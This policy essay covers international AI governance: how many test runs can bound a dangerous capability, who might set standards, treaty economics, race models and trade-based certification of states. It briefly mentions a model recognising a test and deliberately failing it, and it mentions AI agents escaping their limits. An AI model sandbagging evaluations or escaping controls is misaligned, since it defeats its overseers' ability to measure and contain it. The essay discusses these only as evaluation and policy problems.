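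### What 300 failures can prove

Suppose the pass mark is 1% and the model fails every run. How many runs are enough? If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, because at any higher rate n straight failures would be even less likely.

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n. Testers therefore need about 300 runs without a success to show that the rate is below 1% (the exact formula gives 299). After 50 failures in a row, the bound is still about 6%. If the model succeeds once, testers need about 470 runs in total to support the same claim.

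Tests with lower pass marks quickly become expensive. If an attacker could try 1,000 times and governments wanted the overall chance of success to stay below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.001%, and showing that would take roughly 300,000 runs. At an assumed $100 a run, the 300-run test would cost $30,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer, and the larger test would cost $30 million.

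The standard would also have to limit retesting. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a success. If its developer could repeat the whole test ten times and submit the best result, that chance would rise to about 40%. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, well within the limit, would by chance succeed at least once, and so fail, in about a quarter of 300-run tests. An institute therefore needs a rule for when to do further runs before it stops a project worth billions.

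These figures apply only to one task and one way of running the test. A model that failed 300 times on one network might still succeed on another, or by an untested method such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. Spreading the runs over several networks adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. If testers run 30 attempts on each of ten networks, and success depends mostly on the network, the 30 attempts largely repeat each other. The evidence about an eleventh network is then closer to ten runs than to 300, and the upper bound is about 26%.

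Poor elicitation is worse, because extra runs can't correct it. If testers give the model a broken tool, it may fail 300 times out of 300, but the bound will apply only to the model with that tool. Similarly, if a model recognises the test and deliberately fails, the bound will apply only to its behaviour when it does so. The institute therefore needs separate evidence that its testers tried hard enough and that their tasks covered the likely routes of attack. There is no formula as simple as 3/n for either.

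A success is easier to interpret. If a model breaks into a realistic network and testers can confirm how it did so, it has that ability, whatever its average result. A high score on a question-based biology test proves much less, for the reason Righetti gave. Testing laboratory skills directly would require volunteers to work on a harmless substitute for a pathogen. It would also require a comparison group without the model, since some novices would succeed anyway. Three hundred runs would then require hundreds of people to do laboratory work. For biological weapons, a standard will probably have to combine cheaper tests with expert judgement, and governments will find it harder to agree on the result.

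### Who could write such a standard?

ISO and IEC have the broadest membership, and trade law already recognises their standards. Fort identifies several weaknesses besides their slowness. The two bodies respond to proposals from their members instead of setting their own agenda, and they usually review a standard only every five years, though a committee can start sooner. National delegations generally know less about advanced AI than the safety institutes do, so they rely on advice from interested parties at home, including industry. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, which makes the standards harder for researchers and officials in poorer countries to use.

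Fort compares three groups that could write standards with help from the AI safety institutes, and rates each for speed, legitimacy and expertise.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards that would suit it, according to Fort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes in the United States and allied countries | High | Low | High | Tests and safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with US allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
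| ISO and IEC, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary, and ways for systems to connect |

Fort thinks all three could work at once, with the institutes keeping them consistent, and that the allied group could later submit its standards to ISO and IEC. This is sensible for most subjects, but it would put a group that excludes China in charge of the tests that matter most for a treaty. Fort accepts that China might regard the group's standards as illegitimate. Splitting the work differently might help. The allied institutes could begin now on how to run the tests, which is largely a technical question. The pass mark should wait for talks that include China, because it depends on how much risk to accept, which is a political question.

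A version of the allied group already exists. In 2024 governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, where members discussed how hard it is to evaluate AI agents, and it completed its first document on best practice. The document is guidance and not binding, but it gives the institutes a common text to improve.

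Britain's AI Security Institute has the most ambitious national programme. In September 2026 the British prime minister told the UN General Assembly that the UK would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute set out its part on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which explains that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now appear while a company is still developing a model. The institute plans to work with developers on better practices, which could later become the basis of formal standards. It says it does not want to make any of them compulsory.

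The attention to development is welcome, because a test just before release comes too late if a model can already do damage inside the company. The AI Security Institute pointed out in 2024 that government evaluators can also use national security information, which other testers lack, when they assess a model. But a threshold based on secret intelligence would be difficult to defend to other governments, and they could not check it.

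The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. This is partly why its approach is voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but they warn that its access has come under threat. Relying on companies for access gives the institute a reason not to propose tests they would hate. A law guaranteeing access would let it write standards more independently.

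### The developers' own plans

The leading developers began making their own proposals in 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI within five weeks of each other. All three wanted outside testing before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance, though they disagreed about how much power the American government should have, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

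OpenAI added an international proposal on 21 September, shortly before Altman addressed the UN Security Council. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) called for common measurements, common procedures for reporting incidents, and a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other. OpenAI was particularly concerned with AI that helps to improve itself, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) noted that the proposal came soon after talks between the US and China on AI. But OpenAI wanted the United States to lead, and while Beijing might welcome common incident reporting, it probably would not accept American leadership of the whole effort.

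OpenAI has also backed the Appia Foundation, which is trying to make safety practices compatible between companies and countries (OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). Under a later OpenAI proposal, developers would agree on a series of capability limits and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could help to show when a model reaches a limit. But perplexity measures general ability, so it might show when to test a model but not whether that model can break into a network. OpenAI also has not specified the first limit or how a developer would pass the check, and a capability standard needs both.

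The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is the most concrete of the industry plans. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Hassabis, who suggested a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the plan with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

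Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted the American government to oversee the new body. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had reportedly advised Donald Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved, according to Li Jia (2026), writing in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

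By 24 September the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight, and hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify outside auditors, and define what companies must do to fulfil their earlier voluntary promises. Li reports that the working group was still debating whether the Authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up. The group had discussed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not approached everyone on its list. In early December 2026 the Authority was still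 a plan, and no launch had been publicly announced.

The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to such a body. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public. The companies have not explained how the Authority would enforce its rules, and a developer that disliked a ruling could apparently leave.

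### Capture, premature standards and China

Developers have the necessary expertise, and they can write a standard in months because they don't need anyone's permission. But they could set the pass mark so low that every member passes, or write requirements that are easy for a company with a large safety staff and ruinous for a smaller rival.

The second danger worries some people in the industry, according to Li. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, were not expected to face the first round of assessments. But the Authority would decide which models count as frontier models and could include theirs later, so they might have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Stan reports that the critics of self-regulation include Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg. Meta's opposition is also self-interested, since it would prefer fewer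 rules overall.

Government oversight would reduce both dangers, and so would a few rules in the Authority's founding documents. These rules could require it to publish its drafts and the objections to them, as the IPCC does, and to give most votes on pass marks to people who do not work for a developer or hold shares in one. Without such safeguards, governments should treat the Authority's standards as useful drafts and test them before writing them into law or a treaty.

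Setting a standard quickly is risky, whoever writes it, because a developer that passes an official test can tell a court or a regulator that it did what the rules required, even if researchers have since found the test to be poor. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledged in 2024 that the science of measuring AI safety was still relatively immature (Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems on which experts lack a technical consensus from those on which they agree but companies have been slow to act. A standard can help immediately where companies have been slow, but where experts disagree it may only make one side's guess official.

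The American standards agency NIST was more optimistic. In a 2024 plan that Fort summarises, it listed shared practices for testing and evaluation as ready for standards, and methods for interpreting a model's inner workings as needing more research. Its view is compatible with the Forum's if the first standard covers how testers report their results and leaves the pass mark for later. Every institute and developer would have to publish the type of task, the access that testers had, the effort they put into elicitation and the number of runs, including any they discarded. Readers could then see whether a finding of "no dangerous capability" was based on 300 serious attempts or one afternoon of testing. The science is ready for a standard of this kind, though developers could object that the disclosures would embarrass them.

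China's absence is the hardest of these problems to solve by drafting better standards. Neither the institutes' network nor the planned Authority has a Chinese member, and Beijing would have an easy reason to refuse a standard written only by American and allied bodies. Fort notes that some in Washington, for their part, believe that China tries to manipulate international organisations. SC 42 includes both countries but is slow and short of expertise. Direct talks, such as the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected, would be quicker.

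A published reporting standard would at least let Chinese institutes run comparable tests on Chinese models without joining anything. They could not reproduce the full results, because the tasks would have to stay secret. A detailed test of whether a model can break into a hardened network, or guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work, would also help anyone who wanted to train a model to do these things.

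## Why would a state join an AI agreement and keep to it?

Even if every government trusted the same test, each might prefer to free ride on the others' restraint. Economists studying this problem in fisheries and pollution found that, without some outside inducement, treaties attract many members only when they demand little. AI differs from those cases in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder: two states lead the field, the winner of a race might gain a lasting advantage, and a catastrophe would strike the winner too.

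### Ten states and a costly restraint

Nobody can force a state to join a treaty, and members can usually withdraw. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied which agreements could survive under these conditions. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose ten identical states are developing frontier AI. A state that restrains its developers loses 2.5 in income and progress, but the lower risk is worth 1 to every state, including itself. A state that restrains alone therefore loses 1.5 overall, so none does, and all get zero. If all ten restrained, each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

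Now suppose some of these states form an agreement and do whatever is best for the members as a group. Two members would not choose restraint, because each would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Three members would, because each would get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. None of the three wants to leave, since the other two would then give up restraint and the state that left would get zero instead of 0.5. But a fourth state has no reason to join, because it gets 3 from the others' restraint if it stays out and would get only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 as a member. The agreement therefore stops at three members, the smallest whole number that is at least c/b.

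The ten states together then get 22.5, compared with 75 under full membership. Even among a hundred states, only three would join. Wide membership is stable only when restraint brings little net gain. If c were 9.5, members would gain only if all ten states joined, so all ten would join, and each would gain just 0.5. Barrett's models are more general, but they also indicate that treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

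The members could threaten to abandon restraint if anyone left. If all ten states had joined, that threat would work as long as the leaver believed it. But the remaining nine would each still get 6.5 from continuing the restraint, and they would have to give that up to punish one defector. They would be tempted to forgive, and every state knows this in advance. Barrett's second model, which lets states make such threats repeatedly but allows only punishments they would not want to renegotiate afterwards, gives much the same result.

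### Adding trade measures

A penalty is more believable if it doesn't hurt the states that impose it. Suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses t = 0.25 per member as a result. A state that stays out of an agreement with k members then loses 0.25k. If it joins, it avoids that loss but bears the net cost of restraint, c − b = 1.5. It therefore does at least as well by joining once k reaches (c − b)/t = 6.

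| States already in | Newcomer's payoff if it joins | If it stays out, no trade measures | If it stays out, with trade measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.25 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 9 | 6.75 |

When six states have joined, a seventh neither gains nor loses by joining, and each state that joins after that gains. Once all ten are members, none wants to leave. With fewer than six members, the measures are too weak and the agreement shrinks back to three. Drafters can prevent this with a clause that delays the treaty until, say, seven states have ratified it, so that early members don't carry the burden for the rest.

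The example assumes that the states are identical, that each decides once, that everyone can see who is exercising restraint, and that nobody pays anyone else to join. It also assumes that trade measures cost the members nothing and that outsiders don't retaliate. Retaliation would change the result considerably. If each outsider imposed the same cost of 0.25 on every member, a newcomer would escape the members' penalties but face those of the remaining outsiders, and it would benefit from joining only once eight states were members. Barrett later cautioned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy.

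### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) applies a similar argument to real economies. Without cooperation, a country has reason to price carbon only for the harm its emissions do at home. He calculates that the average carbon price would then be about 12% of the efficient level.

In the club that Nordhaus proposes, each member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum. Members also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. The model divides the world into 15 regions, each acting only in its own interest. A coalition is stable if no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving together. Nordhaus ran 44 versions of the model, combining four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide with 11 tariffs from zero to 10%.

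With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3% tariff was enough for the club to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5%. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions found it cheaper to pay the tariff than to comply.

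Nordhaus estimates whether the United States would gain from joining a climate club with a $25 carbon price if all other high-income countries had joined. Without a tariff on non-members, it is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Of that $52.3 billion change, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the tariff and $36.7 billion from charging it to countries still outside. The gain from charging the tariff would shrink as those countries joined.

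Like the ten-state example, the model leaves out retaliation. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid countries to retaliate against them, but he cautioned against using the method for every good cause. He also excluded payments between members from the model, reasoning that a majority could always abandon one division of the gains for another it preferred.

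The $100 case is the most instructive for an AI agreement. A government that expected to lose a decisive technical lead by restraining itself would probably accept a tariff of a few percent rather than join. A club could more easily attract countries with little to give up, such as those that might otherwise host developers trying to escape the rules.

### What the record of treaties can show

Governments have signed thousands of treaties, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and concluded that treaties had mostly failed to achieve their intended effects. According to Global Strategy Lab's summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance were associated with measurable progress, while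 those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security were not.

Of the four design features the team also compared, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, were associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

Barrett's theory predicts this pattern. The benefits of a trade agreement go to its members, who can withdraw them from a country that cheats, but nobody can withdraw the benefits of a safer climate from one country alone.

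However, the method cannot show that enforcement caused the better results, because states choose which treaties to join and how strict to make them. A government that already intends to comply risks little by agreeing to sanctions, so enforcement clauses may be more a sign of members' commitment than the reason a treaty works. These clauses are also common in trade agreements, which might have done well without them.

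The team's method of combining studies also limits what the results show. Poirier and Hoffman explain in a policy brief that the team compared results as different as tariff levels and torture by converting each to a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A Z-statistic shows how confident one can be that an effect exists, but not how large it is. Averages for a whole field can also hide a success like the Montreal Protocol.

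Global Strategy Lab infers that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they contain enforcement mechanisms. This is reasonable advice for drafters, though firmer than the evidence supports. Dropping transparency because the review found no effect from it would be a mistake, since a violation has to be discovered before it can be sanctioned. More encouragingly, Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the review, said in a Nautilus interview, *Do International Treaties Work?*, that treaties negotiated by only a few countries seem to have had more effect.

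### Two leaders who could both lose

The ten-state example fits most countries better than it fits the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues consider their treaty ineffective unless both join, and if they are right, neither can free ride on the other. In an extreme version of the example, each state gets 10 if all restrain and nothing if any state does not. A state that left a full agreement would fall from 7.5 to zero, so everyone would stay, even without trade measures. But a situation in which every state races would also be stable, because a state that restrained alone would lose 2.5 and achieve nothing. Each government would want to restrain if it could be sure that the others would too.

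Rivalry makes it harder for states to join an AI agreement and keep to it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus its opponent's, which is weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. A state that slows down alone therefore becomes less secure. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. The result follows from treating strategic defeat as an immediate risk and loss of control as a more distant one. A government that feared loss of control more than defeat would weigh its options differently.

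Suppose a leading state has an 80% chance of winning an AI race if no catastrophe occurs. It values an equal agreement at 1, victory at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, so the state prefers the agreement. If the risk is 10%, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08, so it races.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly concludes that joining can be in the interest of a state with an 80% chance of winning. If joining is not in the leader's interest, the weaker state can offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to it. In the example, a concession worth slightly more than 0.08 would be enough. The leader might join without a concession if it considered catastrophe worse than defeat. If it valued catastrophe at −1, racing at 10% risk would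 be worth only 0.98.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops this reasoning for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all economically relevant work. In its model, two states each either pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. There are four possible outcomes, depending on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how uncertain the states are that anyone can build such a system.

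- If the feared cost is very high, both states pause, whatever the other does.
- If it is somewhat lower, both prefer a joint pause but will race if they expect the other to.
- In some unequal contests, the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to overtake it.
- If both fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race.

The last outcome is most likely when the two states are nearly level, because a little less caution could then decide the winner. This worsens the prospects for an agreement between the United States and China if they are close competitors. A joint pause is easier to sustain when winning brings less of an advantage, so assurances about how the winner would treat the loser could help as much as warnings about the technology.

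Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and expert surveys. These are weak evidence about the two governments that matter most. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium. The model is still useful, because a reader who disagrees about the level of fear can enter another value and see what changes.

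### Secret advances

Trade measures deter only violations that someone can find. In the ten-state example, if all ten states have joined and one secretly lets its developers carry on, it saves 1.5. If the other nine catch it and restrict trade, it loses 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only if they catch at least two violations in three, and do so before the cheater gains an advantage that trade measures cannot reverse.

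*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how much time a state would have to respond to a violation. In its scenario, two powers agree to pause when one is about six months behind. If the follower broke the agreement at once, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, because it could no longer learn as much from the leader's new work. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret restart would go faster the later it began. If the follower restarted after 24 months, it would need less than six months to reach that level.

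With less time to respond, each side has to monitor the other more closely. Cooperation remains possible as long as neither country's monitoring costs exceed its gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this holds until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to month 31.8, while doubling it would mean the agreement was never worthwhile. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, so they are not forecasts. But they show that spending on better verification can help catch cheating and also, by making monitoring less expensive, make it practical for more governments to keep to an agreement. Gan counts only money and effort, but opening a data centre to a rival's inspectors may also expose military secrets.

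An AI race makes monitoring harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that competition encourages secrecy and would hamper cooperation between the United States and China on essential safety research. Governments that wait until a race is well under way may therefore find verification harder just when they need more of it.

### Companies inside the states

Governments sign treaties, but private companies train most frontier models and have their own reasons to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two states and lists the absence of private developers and smaller countries among its limitations.

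In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each gains from finishing earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The size of the difference is uncertain because the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the strength of the competition to an assumed racing speed.

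The more reliable finding is that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties or limit on speed. In the model, the accord could reduce risk through better safety work but would not slow the race.

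A government can impose a common rule on its own companies without a treaty, but a foreign competitor may keep going. In the two-power model, some domestic rules, including a monthly ceiling on risk, lower the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe but raise the chance of one somewhere in the world. These rules slow the leader late in development, and the follower can then catch up when the technology is most dangerous. Domestic law and an international agreement therefore depend on each other more than the usual advice to start with domestic law suggests.

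Companies may also want their government to make a deal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing frontier AI development, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. A chief executive who would lose by slowing down alone can sincerely favour a rule that slows everyone. Critics reply that such a rule could mainly protect the companies already ahead. Both may be true, and a treaty that needs the companies' cooperation will probably have to leave them some profits worth protecting.

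### When does information slow the race?

A government deciding whether to race would want to know how far ahead its rival is and how dangerous the technology is. Models of AI races suggest that these two kinds of information can have quite different effects.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when teams learn about each other's capabilities. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and nothing if there is a disaster, so e measures the enmity between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the three versions of the model, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

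When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), where e is enmity, or equivalently if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader must therefore limit s to Δ/e to stay in front. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the lead raises that chance to 75%.

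Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger, averaged over all possible leads, increases as teams know more about each other. This would be awkward for an AI agreement, since verification and common tests reveal how capable each side is.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify the result. Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance does more to improve the chance of victory. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes the effects of publishing capabilities most fully. States compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but cut corners to win if they discover that they are close. Openness is therefore most dangerous between close rivals who believe that a small lead would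 decide the race. Many people in Washington and Beijing describe their own contest in roughly this way.

Two other findings suggest that the lagging state needs particular attention. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study with human players, found that trailing in the race pushed participants towards unsafe choices. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back from using a risky technology until it has caught up, but intense hostility can remove this restraint. Both findings count against an agreement that keeps one side in second place and offers it nothing, although laboratory players may not behave as governments would.

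Information about the danger itself is more likely to help. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose risk of a shared disaster grows as their capabilities run ahead of safety knowledge. The firms race if the risk is low and slow down so that safety can keep up if it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think these results may also apply to the United States and China.

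A simple example shows how high the risk must be for both firms to benefit from restraint. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge advances at half the speed at which the firms can develop AI. If they slow to the pace of safety, profits grow by 5%. If the yearly risk of disaster from racing is constant, both are better off slowing down when it exceeds 5%. Each might still race at that level of risk, because a firm that moves ahead alone also takes business from its rival. Credible evidence that the risk was 20% could make restraint attractive to both, while a reassuring study that put it at 1% would lead them to speed up. Faster progress on safety also makes restraint more attractive, because the firms give up less profit growth by waiting for it.

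The evidence has to convince both sides. If only the leading state takes it seriously, that state may pause and give the other a chance to overtake it. An assessment that both governments accept is more useful here than a better one that only one of them believes, which is a reason for Chinese and American scientists to write it together.

Some evidence of danger can also encourage states to race. Roussel and colleagues find that states are more willing to pause when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. A report that such a system is dangerous and only two years away would lead states to expect more harm from losing control, but it would also make them less doubtful that the system can be built. Hiding progress would not solve this problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain the longer firms can conceal new capabilities, because a cheater can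 build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Sharing research has a different effect from publishing scores. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Governments are unlikely to require this of their leading laboratories, because foreign rivals would read the findings too.

Governments can be more selective about what they share. An account of how AI agents escaped their limits, such as the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, would tell a rival a good deal about the danger but little about how to get ahead. A rival would learn mostly how far behind it is from a table of benchmark scores. If the United States and China exchange only a few kinds of information at first, reports of failures would be safer to share than rankings of their best models.

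## Can access to markets be made to depend on compliance?

Trade measures could hold an AI agreement together once enough states had joined, at least in the ten-state example. To use them, governments would have to decide which products to restrict, what a state must do to avoid the restrictions, and who judges whether it has done so. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out the most detailed plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose certifying states, which they call jurisdictional certification.

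### Certifying states instead of companies

The plan has five steps.

1. Governments with leading AI industries regulate developers at home and help other countries to build similar agencies.
2. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) works with these regulators on minimum standards. For example, states might have to license the development and release of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
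3. The IAIO examines whether each state has written the standards into law and can enforce them. It monitors companies directly only if their own government asks it to.
4. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to sell those states specialised chips and other inputs.
5. After a transition period, the IAIO can make these trade restrictions a condition of certification.

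Suppose a company in an uncertified state trains a model that reads X-rays. Hospitals in certified states could not buy it, and manufacturers in those states could not sell scanners containing it to other certified states.

Certifying states rather than companies helps to protect trade secrets. International inspectors in a leading laboratory could learn how it trains its models, and some governments might join the scheme for that purpose. If American officials check American companies, the IAIO only has to check the officials. But other governments then have to trust a regulator to be strict with some of its own country's most valuable companies. Those governments could also make their own checks, as the United States does in aviation.

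The fifth step addresses a problem Barrett identified, that members would often rather forgive a defector than punish it. Under this rule, a state that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would continue unless members acted together to stop it. Trager and colleagues concede that the rule could backfire. If a very large market left, the others would have to cut it off or relax the rule, and the scheme might not survive.

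Scientists from China and the West made a similar call in September 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice. They wanted national safety authorities to agree, through an international body, on minimum measures such as registering models. States could enforce these by "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards", according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which gives no further details. The meeting's four convenors included two prominent Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). The idea therefore has some support in China, though neither speaks for its government.

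*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes making market access depend on compliance by companies instead of states. Governments would license private regulators, and a company that satisfied one of them could sell in every country that recognised that regulator. In one example, a facial recognition company gains access to Canada and Japan by letting a regulator audit its training data, while another company gains access to Canada and the United Arab Emirates through audits by juries. Countries would not have to agree on a single legal standard, which would make the system easier to start. But no government would have to take responsibility for the developers on its territory, and a developer with no interest in foreign sales could ignore the system.

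### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, each party to the Montreal Protocol had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. For the main CFCs, the ban began in January 1990. The parties later banned exports to non-parties too, and imports from them of refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols and other products containing CFCs. A non-party could be exempted if it met the protocol's limits and reported its data. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a decision on applying this exemption to Colombia.

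The parties could do serious damage to outsiders because they included the main producers of CFCs and the richest markets. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) considers South Korea, which joined in 1992, perhaps the most important case. Korean factories made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52% a year later, so Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and electronics manufacturers commonly used CFCs as solvents. Those exports were at risk because the protocol required the parties to consider banning products made with CFCs, even if none remained in them.

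A year later, the protocol's technology panel reported that CFC solvents left no detectable trace in electronics. It advised against banning products made with the chemicals, because the cost of testing would greatly outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer, and the parties agreed. Some of the pressure on Korea had therefore come from a threat the parties could not have carried out.

Despite the trade bans, very few developing countries other than Mexico joined before 1990, and India and China made it clear that they would join only if they received enough money. The parties then created a fund. The OECD cannot separate the effect of the fund from that of the trade measures, but it concludes that the fund was critical to bringing in India and China, after which almost every other country had a strong interest in joining.

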